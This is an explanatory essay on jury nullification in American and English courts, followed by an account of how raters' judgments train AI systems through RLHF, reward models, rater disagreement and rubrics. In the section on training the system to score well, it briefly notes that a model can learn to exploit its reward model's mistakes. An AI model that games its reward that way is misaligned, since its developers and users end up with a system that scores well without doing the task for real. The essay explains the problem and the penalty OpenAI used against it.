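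Judges disagreed in *United States v. Dougherty* (1972) about whether to tell jurors that they have this power. The defendants, opponents of the Vietnam War who had broken into Dow Chemical's Washington office, asked the trial judge to tell the jury. He refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Judge Leventhal, in the majority, admired some of history's nullifying juries but feared chaos if judges announced the power to every jury. He made a comparison with speed limits: drivers know they can go a little over the limit, but if the authorities raised it to the speed people actually drive, people would drive faster still. Judge Bazelon, who dissented, trusted jurors not to free anyone truly dangerous.

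Leventhal assumed that jurors learn about their power to nullify informally, for example from the news. But *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier, 2001) cites a survey in which no more than 5 per cent of people eligible for jury service in New York City knew about it. If that is typical, whether a defendant benefits depends largely on whether a juror happens to have read about nullification or thinks of it independently.

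Diamond objects to the courts' position for a different reason: American judges commonly tell jurors that they "must" convict if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and she calls this a lie. A juror who hears "must" may reasonably conclude that acquittal is impossible, though the word could be defended as describing a duty, which can exist even if nobody enforces it. Diamond would have judges say only that jurors need proof before they can convict, which is true and doesn't rule out acquitting despite the proof.

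Judges can dismiss jurors who refuse to follow the law, if they can identify them. *United States v. Thomas* (1997) began with a federal drug trial in which the defendants and one juror, known as Juror No. 5, were Black. Other jurors complained that he squeaked his shoe on the floor, rustled cough-drop wrappers and said "yes" when defence lawyers made a point. When deliberations began, he held out for acquittal. The judge questioned the jurors one by one. Some thought Juror No. 5 opposed the drug laws, while others thought he found the evidence weak. The judge removed him, and the remaining eleven convicted most of the defendants.

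The appeals court overturned the convictions. It called nullification a violation of the juror's oath and agreed that it was a ground for dismissal. But it held that a judge must keep a juror if there is any possibility that the complaint against them stems from their view of the evidence. It warned that when most jurors want to convict, they can easily persuade themselves that anyone who disagrees is defying the law.

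In the California case *People v. Williams* (2001), a juror told the judge that he would not convict a man of the misdemeanour of having sex with a minor, because he thought it wrong to stain the man's record for life. The judge removed him, and the state's highest court upheld the removal. These decisions favour jurors who keep quiet, because a juror who says he objects to the law can lose his seat, while one who claims to doubt the police will probably keep it.

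### From Zenger to Emmett Till

The most famous American example is the 1735 trial of John Peter Zenger, a New York printer charged with seditious libel after his newspaper ran articles criticizing the royal governor, William Cosby. His lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, admitted that Zenger had published the articles but told the jurors that the articles were true, which the law at the time didn't accept as a defence. Chief Justice DeLancey asked for a special verdict on whether Zenger had published the articles, so that the court could decide whether they were seditious. The jurors promptly returned a general verdict of not guilty.

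Juries in the northern states acquitted people who had broken the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 by helping enslaved people escape. During Prohibition, many juries wouldn't convict people for selling alcohol. Historians infer much of this from low conviction rates, so some of these acquittals may have had ordinary causes, such as a witness the jury didn't believe.

Juries in the segregated South used the same power to protect white people who had attacked Black people. In September 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. A few months later, the two men described the killing in a paid magazine interview. Because of the acquittal, the state could not try them for the murder again.

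Clay Conrad, who defends nullification, argues that Southern police and prosecutors deserve much of the blame for such acquittals because they barely tried to win the cases. Officials also kept Black people off the juries. This makes the acquittals a poor guide to what a representative jury would do, but it doesn't excuse the jurors. Even in Till's case, the defence gave the jurors a doubt to rely on by suggesting that the body from the river was someone else's.

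According to Hannaford-Agor and Hans, the legal scholar Darryl Brown thinks nullification can be consistent with the rule of law when jurors object to an unjust law, an unjust use of a fair law, or serious misconduct by the government, but not when they acquit out of prejudice. The distinction is sensible, but no court can apply it, because it depends on reasons that jurors don't have to give. A prejudiced juror may also sincerely believe that he is following his conscience.

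Nullification usually means acquitting a defendant despite the law, but jurors can also ignore the law to a defendant's disadvantage. The danger is smaller because a judge can correct a wrongful conviction, but a single juror can still prevent an acquittal. Dan Kennedy, who writes about the news media, discusses a possible example from September 2026, when Lindsay Clancy was on trial in Massachusetts for killing her three children. Her defence was insanity, and the jury could not agree. According to the foreperson, the one juror who held out "admitted he had reasonable doubt" but still refused to find her not guilty by reason of insanity. If that is accurate, he disregarded the law, since Massachusetts prosecutors must prove sanity beyond a reasonable doubt.

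### Butler's proposal and its critics

Paul Butler, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1995 that Black jurors should acquit some Black defendants they believe are guilty. He thought American democracy had failed Black people, who could not outvote the majority that passed harsh criminal laws, and that they therefore had no moral duty to enforce those laws as jurors. He also believed many Black communities would be better off if nonviolent offenders stayed home instead of going to prison.

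Under Butler's proposal, a juror's decision would depend on the crime. Jurors would convict people of murder, rape and other violent crimes whenever the evidence proved guilt. For nonviolent crimes without a victim, such as possessing drugs, there would be a presumption in favour of acquittal. For theft and similar offences, jurors would consider nullification but not presume it. A juror might acquit a poor woman who stole from Tiffany's, for example, but convict her if she stole from her neighbour.

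The legal scholar Andrew Leipold objected to encouraging jurors to take a defendant's race into account. White jurors could claim the same freedom, as they did in Mississippi. Butler can answer that his jurors would be resisting an unjust system, while the Mississippi jurors were defending one. That moral difference is real, but a rule that lets jurors act on it also relies on them to judge which situation they are in.

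Randall Kennedy, a legal scholar, argued that Butler's plan would hurt law-abiding Black people, who are especially likely to be victims of crime. Jurors would also find it hard to follow the plan well, because they usually don't learn about a defendant's criminal record and so can't easily tell a harmless drug user from one who is violent at home. And prosecutors who expected Black jurors to nullify would have another reason to strike them.

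The plan would probably produce more hung juries than acquittals. If one in ten potential jurors followed it, most twelve-person juries would include at least one of them, but few would include more than two. Prosecutors can retry a defendant after a hung jury, so he might spend longer in jail waiting for a second trial.

Butler has not given up the idea. *You Have This Superpower* (Turley, 2026) quotes a 2016 article in which Butler wrote that nullification lets jurors "send the message that Black lives matter". Turley, also a law professor, objects mainly that such campaigns encourage jurors to lie when they swear to follow the law. This is a serious problem for a planned campaign, because a juror who arrives intending to acquit has to hide it during jury selection. A juror who first decides during the trial that a conviction would be unjust has not lied to anyone.

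### How mock jurors treat a law they dislike

Mock jurors bend the law even when nobody mentions nullification. Horowitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man sued a car maker after a defective fuel filter exploded and killed his wife. The company had known about the defect, but it had recalled the car and tried repeatedly to reach him. Under comparative fault, mock juries gave him 40 per cent of the blame on average, and none found him blameless. Other juries had to apply the older all-or-nothing rule that defeated Nathan Goodman's widow, under which a plaintiff who is partly at fault recovers nothing. They gave him only 26 per cent of the blame on average, and 45 per cent of them found him blameless. More than half of the juries that did find him partly at fault awarded him damages anyway.

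In nearly every jury that found the man blameless, a juror had said aloud that the rule was unfair. These juries also focused on the evidence that supported their verdict and neglected the rest.

Irwin Horowitz, a psychologist, tested Leventhal's fear of chaos in 1985. He assigned 270 people to 45 juries of six and played each jury a recording of one of three criminal trials, all with strong evidence of guilt. The defendant was a robber who had killed a grocer, a drunk driver who had killed a pedestrian, or a nurse who had ended the life of a patient dying of cancer. Some juries heard standard instructions. Others heard Maryland's instructions that the law was not binding on them. A third group heard that they represented the community, that they had the final authority on whether to apply the law, and that "nothing would bar" them from acquitting if a conviction would be unjust.

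The Maryland instructions made no difference to the verdicts. The most explicit instructions led to more acquittals of the nurse and didn't affect the robber's case. They also made juries harsher towards the drunk driver, which is odd because they gave jurors permission only to acquit. Diamond suggests that the instructions made jurors feel less bound by the law in general. The recorded deliberations fit this explanation, since these juries spent less time on the evidence and more on their own experiences.

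Horowitz had only five juries for each combination of the three cases and three sets of instructions. *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, 1988) repeated the experiment with 144 juries and let lawyers address nullification too. Juries again became more lenient to sympathetic defendants and harsher to the drunk driver, whether they heard about nullification from the judge or from the defence lawyer. The effect was weaker when the prosecutor reminded them of their duty to follow the law. Diamond notes that the defence lawyer's argument had less influence than the judge's instruction. She would therefore let defence lawyers choose whether to raise nullification, since a lawyer for a drunk driver could decide not to mention it.

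Letting jurors follow their conscience could also give prejudice more influence over verdicts. Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (1999) tested this in four studies, reported in *Informing Jurors of Their Nullification Power*. In three of them, a tornado had cut off a hospital, and a doctor gave a patient the only available blood, which had not been screened for HIV. The patient later died of AIDS. Mock jurors who heard explicit nullification instructions were more lenient, as expected. Mock jurors in general were more likely to find the doctor guilty if she was a woman, or if the penalty was a $500 fine instead of 25 years in prison, but these biases were no stronger with nullification instructions than with standard ones. However, nullification instructions did increase the advantage of a senior doctor over a junior one when people decided alone, though not when they decided in juries.

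The fourth study was about an ordinary assault outside a bar. Participants were more likely to convict a defendant named Carlos Ramierez than one named Robert Johnson, but again the instructions didn't widen the gap. Diamond points out that none of the studies compared Black and white defendants, the comparison that matters most for American juries.

Later experiments were less reassuring. In 2006 Horowitz and other researchers gave mock jurors irrelevant information about a murder victim's character. The information affected verdicts more when jurors had heard nullification instructions, and these jurors were more likely to acquit when the victim was unsympathetic. *Jury Nullification Instructions as Amplifiers of Bias* reports a follow-up that added a warning not to confuse feelings about the victim with concern about an unfair law. Despite the warning, the victim's character affected the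 verdicts of people who had heard about nullification, and only theirs. This time, however, they were more likely to convict when the victim was unsympathetic.

Horowitz (2008), in *Jury Nullification*, concluded that Leventhal's fear of chaos had some support after all, although most of the research still showed jurors using the power carefully. The reversal is hard to interpret. If nullification instructions make jurors' feelings matter more, in a direction nobody can predict, that is close to what Leventhal feared. But the two experiments point in opposite directions, and both results could be partly due to chance. A judge could not use either one to predict which defendants would suffer.

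### Looking for nullification in real trials

Hannaford-Agor and Hans looked for nullification in 372 felony trials in four cities, using data from the same project as the later comparison of judges and juries. They asked jurors to rate the fairness of the law and of the legally correct outcome from 1 to 7. They didn't ask jurors directly whether they had ignored the law, because a yes might have given one side grounds for an appeal, and jurors who had ignored it might well have denied it.

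Jurors mostly thought the law was fair, with an average rating of 5.7. The average was 6.0 on juries that convicted on most charges, 5.3 on those that mostly acquitted, and 5.2 on those that failed to agree on at least one charge. Doubts about the law may have led to acquittals, but jurors who found the evidence weak may also have thought it unfair to prosecute. Juries that acquitted were less worried about the consequences of a conviction than juries that convicted, but jurors answered both questions after the verdict.

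A better sign of nullification would be an acquittal or a hung jury despite strong evidence, combined with a low rating for fairness. The researchers therefore picked out the trials in which the jurors or the judge thought that the evidence strongly favoured the prosecution:

| Who thought the evidence was strong | Trials | Convicted on most charges | Mixed verdicts | Acquitted on most charges | Hung on any charge | Possible nullification |
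| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The jurors | 53 | 46 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The judge | 126 | 82 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 7 |

The last column contains nine different trials, about 2 per cent of the 372, and most of them look doubtful as examples of nullification. In seven, the judge thought the evidence was strong, but the jurors found it more ambiguous. One of the other two was a drug case in which jurors didn't find the police very believable and worried about a harsh sentence. They still convicted the defendant of one offence, and he went to prison for at least five years. The other was a sexual assault case in which the judge thought the evidence favoured the defence.

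Outright nullification was therefore probably rare in these courts, but 2 per cent isn't an upper limit. Jurors who dislike a law may persuade themselves that a witness was lying, as the liberation hypothesis predicts when the evidence is close, and then report that the evidence was weak. Prosecutors may also avoid trials they expect to lose because of jurors' sympathies, and judges dismiss people who admit they won't apply the law.

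Objections to the law mattered more in hung juries. Concerns about fairness played some part in 12 of the 46 trials that ended without a verdict on at least one charge, but were the only cause of the deadlock in three. In another case, which CBS filmed in Arizona in 1997, one juror held out partly because he thought the law unfair. A second jury convicted the defendant.

There is only limited evidence that race explains nullification. Juries with more Black members rated the law as less fair, but so did juries with less trust in the police and the courts. The jury's racial mix made no significant difference to how jurors rated the fairness of the legally correct outcome once the researchers controlled for the evidence and trust in the courts. High acquittal rates are also weak evidence. In 1995, Bronx juries acquitted more than 40 per cent of Black defendants charged with felonies, and commentators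 attributed this to nullification. Horowitz and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because nobody had compared the strength of the cases or the conduct of the police.

### Trainings and grand juries in Washington

American campaigners have long tried to tell jurors about their power to nullify, which judges won't do. In 2002 they asked South Dakota voters to let defendants argue against the law itself in court, and 78 per cent voted no. Today some of the most active groups oppose imprisonment in general. Beyond Criminal Courts' *Voting "Not Guilty"*, a toolkit for jurors, presents nullification as one way to "disrupt the carceral state". Libertarians also defend the jury's power. In *The Conscience of the Courtroom*, published by the Cato Institute, Fox (2026) argues that America's founders made the jury a check on prosecutors and that modern courts have taken this power away.

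In Washington, the groups Free DC and Harriet's Wildest Dreams have run training sessions for potential jurors. Crozier and Deese (2026), in *House GOP investigates DC jury nullification trainings by leftists*, reported on 13 October that the House oversight committee had asked activists for documents about the sessions. The committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, accused the groups of telling jurors to put personal beliefs before the law. Fulton (2026), in *House Oversight Chair Is Using His Power to Investigate DC Organizers*, reports that local organizations see the inquiry as part of a pattern of intimidation. Turley condemns the campaigns but thinks the First Amendment protects their advice and that investigating them could chill free speech.

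Explaining the power to jurors is different from teaching them to hide their intentions. The Washington Examiner's *GOP lawmaker targets left-wing jury nullification trainings in DC* describes materials from another network, Freedom Trainers, that reportedly advise people to seem neutral during jury selection and then vote to acquit "for any reason". A juror who follows this advice may be punished for lying, even though *Bushell's Case* protects the vote. In the 1990s, a Colorado court held juror Laura Kriho in contempt for not disclosing her involvement in a campaign to legalize marijuana. An appeals court reversed the decision because the trial court had relied on what other jurors said about her motives.

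The dispute intensified after grand juries in Washington began to reject prosecutors' cases. A grand jury is a group of citizens, larger than a trial jury, that decides whether the evidence is strong enough to charge someone with a serious crime. It hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. Federal grand juries have almost never refused to charge, according to Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026).

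The best-known refusal was in the case of Sean Dunn, who threw a sandwich at a border officer in August 2025. A video shows the throw, and Dunn admitted it at the scene. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The $40 million network training activists to lie their way onto juries*, prosecutors reduced the charge to a misdemeanour after the grand jury refused to indict him, and a trial jury acquitted him in November 2025. Among the recent American cases, this acquittal is the most likely to be nullification, because nobody disputed what Dunn did. But the jurors may instead have decided that throwing a sandwich wasn't the kind of assault the law covers, in which case they were applying the law, much as a jury does when it decides whether someone took "reasonable care" over a spill.

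The grand juries' refusals to indict are not nullification in the strict sense, since they acquit nobody and prosecutors can try again. Some probably reflected weak evidence. On 27 October 2026, a grand jury declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her 2022 testimony to Congress about the Capitol riot. Part of that testimony repeated what a colleague had told her, so it would have been hard to show that she had lied. The magazine Reason argues that grand juries refused in this and similar cases because the prosecutions were political and lacked adequate evidence.

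Three days later, another grand jury refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which drew on a New York Times story. The report doesn't establish whether the jurors doubted the evidence or objected to the prosecution. Lynch, in *Flummoxed Republicans investigate why DC juries don’t trust Trump*, relays a local newspaper's view that nobody can know this without access to jurors' thoughts.

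The trainers nevertheless see the failed indictments as signs of success, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside the leftist network working to sabotage Trump's DC prosecutions*, and their critics see them as signs of sabotage. Harriet's Wildest Dreams held only five workshops in 2025, which are unlikely to have reached many grand jurors in a city of about 700,000 people. Distrust of the prosecutors is therefore a better explanation than training. That distrust could lead jurors to doubt good evidence as well as to reject weak cases.

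### Protest trials in England

English judges can't order a jury to convict either. In 1985 the civil servant Clive Ponting stood trial for leaking documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. He admitted sending them to a member of Parliament, and the judge's directions left him almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him. In 2024 the High Court refused to allow contempt proceedings against Trudi Warner, a retired social worker who had stood outside a London court with a sign telling jurors they could acquit according to their conscience.

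Acquittals of protesters aren't necessarily nullification, because the law sometimes gives protesters a defence. People accused of criminal damage could argue, for example, that they honestly believed an owner who knew the circumstances of the damage would have consented to it. A jury that accepted this argument was applying the law, even if its conclusion seemed unlikely. In 2024 the Court of Appeal largely removed this defence for climate protesters by ruling that the dangers of climate change aren't part of those circumstances. When defendants have no such defence and don't dispute the facts, an acquittal is a stronger sign of nullification.

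On 25 November 2026, a jury cleared five activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters in London. Extinction Rebellion's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026) called the verdict a "victory for common sense". The jurors may have nullified the law because they sympathized with the protest, or they may have doubted the evidence. Prosecutors in a conspiracy case have to prove that each defendant joined an agreement to commit the crime, and broken windows alone don't prove that. The campaign's celebration doesn't show which explanation is right.

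Other trials that supporters describe as defiance ended without a jury acquittal. In August 2026 an Old Bailey jury considered charges against eight people over a Palestine Action raid on a factory near Bristol belonging to the arms company Elbit Systems. After more than 37 hours, the jurors could not reach verdicts on seven of them, and they convicted the eighth of criminal damage. Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026) makes this sound like a collective refusal. The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action trial jury discharged after 37 hours of deliberations* (2026) has the more accurate headline, because a jury that unanimously rejected the prosecution would have acquitted. The judge had already dropped a charge of violent disorder against one defendant for lack of evidence, whereas nullification means that a jury acquits despite sufficient evidence.

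In June, another jury had failed to reach a verdict after 17 hours on four activists accused of damaging an aerospace factory (The Jewish Chronicle, *Jury fails to reach verdict in trial of Palestine activists*, 2026). But that same month, a judge jailed four activists known as the Filton Four (Morning Star, *Hundreds-strong protest outside court where judge jails Filton Four*, 2026).

In spiked's *Is Palestine hysteria threatening the integrity of jury trials?* (2026), the columnist Luke Gittos defends jurors' freedom to follow their conscience even when he hates the result. Researchers can't find out how often English jurors do so, because they aren't allowed to ask jurors why they voted as they did.

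## How raters' judgments train an AI system

A jury's verdict settles one dispute, while a rater's judgment combines with thousands of others to shape how an AI system answers everyone. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This teaches it a lot about language, but not which of many possible replies a person would want. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, so developers train the system on raters' judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies have since changed parts of the process, but they still use raters.

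### Choosing and instructing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It used a screening test to look for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two common checks on raters: whether they agree with one another about the same example, and whether they agree with experts. These checks catch careless raters but can also exclude careful people with unusual views.

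OpenAI's contractors received written instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if that was very unclear. If a user asked for something harmful, the most helpful answer might also be the most dangerous. OpenAI put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore prefer one answer when labeling training data and another in the evaluation.

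At first, raters also had to say whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They asked instead whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, or contained sexual or violent content. In legal terms, they replaced a standard with something closer to a set of rules, though "inappropriate" still leaves much to the rater's judgment.

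### Turning comparisons into scores

The contractors first wrote good answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the system's answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Raters who compare answers don't need a shared scale, just as jurors don't when they rank cases instead of naming sums of money.

People can't judge every answer a system tries during training, so developers use the comparisons to build a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula:

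P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50 per cent chance of being the rater's choice. If A scores one point more than B, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points more, 88 per cent. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

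Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent and 2.30 if it was 10 per cent, so the largest penalties are for confident mistakes.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The penalty is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.6, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But a 60 to 40 split can come about in very different ways:

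| Who the raters are | Each rater's chance of choosing A | Expected split | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people mildly inclined to A | 60% for everyone | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
| Two camps, each certain | 100% for 60 people, 0% for the other 40 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |

In the first group, almost anyone would be content with either answer. In the second, 40 people firmly reject A. Asking everyone again would reveal the difference, because about 48 per cent of the first group would change their answer and nobody in the second would. But developers often ask only one person about each prompt, and a standard reward model is trained without information about who made each choice, so it gives A the same small lead in both cases.

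### Training the system to score well

In the last step, the system answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The system can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the system's answers move away from those it would have given before this step.

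The weaker that penalty is, the less often the system gives the minority's preferred answer. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to give A or B, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher. In theory, training that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 1, the system gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time. A narrow majority among raters can therefore produce a system that almost always gives the majority's answer, even though the reward model recorded the split accurately.

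Raters' judgments made a large difference to InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of its largest version to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and they also preferred those of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But the people judging the result came from the same hiring platforms as the raters who had helped train it. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had warned that such a test shows only that the system has learned to please its raters, not that their ratings capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues likewise described InstructGPT only as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

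### What happens to hidden differences

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what a reward model learns when raters differ in ways its training data doesn't record. They call these differences hidden context, which can include a rater's income, religion or passing mood, or the instructions the rater was following.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20 per cent gain twenty points. Mentioning the grants then adds an average of 3.2 points per user. But if everyone chooses the answer that suits them, 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out,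 and the system learns to do so.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. With two answers, this is the same as majority rule. With three or more, an answer that most raters rank first can lose, and raters can sometimes get the result they want by lying about their preferences.

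Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, A, C. The 40 could pretend to think A is the worst:

| Answer | Comparisons won if everyone is honest | Comparisons won if the 40 rank A last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

The lie makes B rank first, although 60 of the 100 raters still say they prefer A to B. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to lie this way and rarely knows what the other raters think. The risk is more realistic when a company trains on feedback from its users, some of whom may be campaigning for something.

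Hidden differences aren't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the reward model will usually rank answers by their average benefit. Giving strong preferences less weight can also be safer, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous. But comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each person, so no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data.

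The same researchers proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of these and the more harmless one in the other half, so the hidden difference was in the question they were asked rather than in the raters. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The figure fell to 13 per cent when one version of the new model ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges. Its accuracy at recognizing helpful answers to harmless prompts was only slightly lower, at 66 per cent instead of 68.

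A wide range of scores for an answer suggests that people disagree about it or that individuals are unsure of it. Developers can't tell which from the range alone, so they would still need to record who made each choice.

### How often raters agree

In the 2019 OpenAI study, researchers and hired raters chose the same one of four summaries 46 per cent of the time, when guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement. In pairwise comparisons, guessing would produce 50 per cent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported agreement of about 65 per cent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, reached 77.3 per cent.

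An average agreement rate like 72.6 per cent gives little information about where raters disagree. They might split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or they might be unanimous on about 45 per cent and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, more than half of the data would contain no common preference to learn.

More recent figures are similar or slightly higher. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 comparisons. AI graders agreed with the humans about as often, in some cases up to 90 per cent of the time, and with one another more than 90 per cent of the time.

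When people are divided, agreement with human raters is weak evidence that an AI grader can replace one. Suppose 80 per cent of raters always prefer one kind of answer and 20 per cent always prefer another. Two raters picked at random agree 68 per cent of the time. A grader that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 80 per cent of the time, so it scores higher than a human rater even though it never reflects the minority's preference. AI graders may also agree with one another because they share biases.

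Some disagreement disappears when raters explain themselves. For *ToxiREX* (2026), raters answered several questions about toxic online comments, and they all gave the same answer for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences. Some were mistakes, and in others the raters accepted that all the answers were correct at once. After allowing for these, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. In most of the remaining disagreements, raters read a comment differently but accepted that the other reading was valid.

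*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing one. Raters who agreed were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. Rereading may improve judgment, but going back and forth probably just means that the two answers were hard to choose between.

Most research attributes disagreement to differences between raters. Jury learning, for example, keeps dissenting raters' views separate instead of merging them into a majority label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may also judge differently under different conditions. Both explanations could be true of the same data, so there is good reason to ask some raters the same question twice.

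### Differences within countries, and answers nobody offers

Developers can't study disagreement if only one person judges each prompt, as was the case in two of the best-known public datasets. Anthropic's 2022 data came from 115 raters, who made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average. PRISM, from 2024, was much more diverse, with participants from 75 countries according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), but it had far fewer comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected a larger dataset at Meta, called Community Alignment:

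| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Before building it, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values. In some sets, one was traditional or religious, another secular, and a third balanced between them. Other sets contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security.

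In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Because people in the same country disagree so much, balancing raters by country wouldn't be enough to represent these views.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41 per cent of people had preferences in the range that the models covered. The AI grader that classified these answers had been right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time on the answers written for the survey. Its errors are probably too few to explain such a one-sided result. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

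In training, raters can choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually sample these answers independently, from one model or several. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four answers produced this way contained none that was traditional, or none that stressed security. If a grieving user would have liked an answer that appealed to their faith, but all four answers are secular, the rater's choice can't reveal that preference.

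To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They then used an AI grader to choose the answers that fitted a given set of values, and trained models on those choices. Training on ordinary sets of answers barely changed the models' values, but models trained on the varied sets beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A company that wants to learn from a diverse group of raters therefore also has to give them diverse answers.

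### What has moved to principles, rubrics and AI graders

AI models now make some of the judgments that OpenAI's contractors made in 2022. Late that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used an AI model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness according to a list of written principles, while human raters continued to judge helpfulness. Anthropic later used a similar method to train Claude's character. Claude wrote several answers to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of traits, and a reward model learned from the rankings.

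The principles have since grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and plays a "crucial role" in training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aiming to match the values in that document. Many questions that raters once settled one comparison at a time, such as what Claude should do when helpfulness conflicts with safety, now have a written answer or at least guidance. People at Anthropic wrote the document, so the judgment has moved from raters to them as well as to machines.

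But people still compare outputs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the better output, and adversarial testing means trying to make the model misbehave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in how Anthropic described the training of its November models, so crowd workers probably still do this work.

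For professional work, AI companies increasingly rely on rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a computer can check whether a program runs, but no objective test can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals to spell out what good work in their field looks like. The feature follows a copywriter it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor, a company that has sold training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

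An AI grader can then apply the rubric to any number of answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward, which multiplies the score on each criterion by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for a question about a fall in a supermarket. The answer should mention the time limit for suing (weight 3), explain that the shopper's own carelessness may reduce her damages (weight 2), and avoid promising that she will win (weight 5). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria earns 8 points out of 10.

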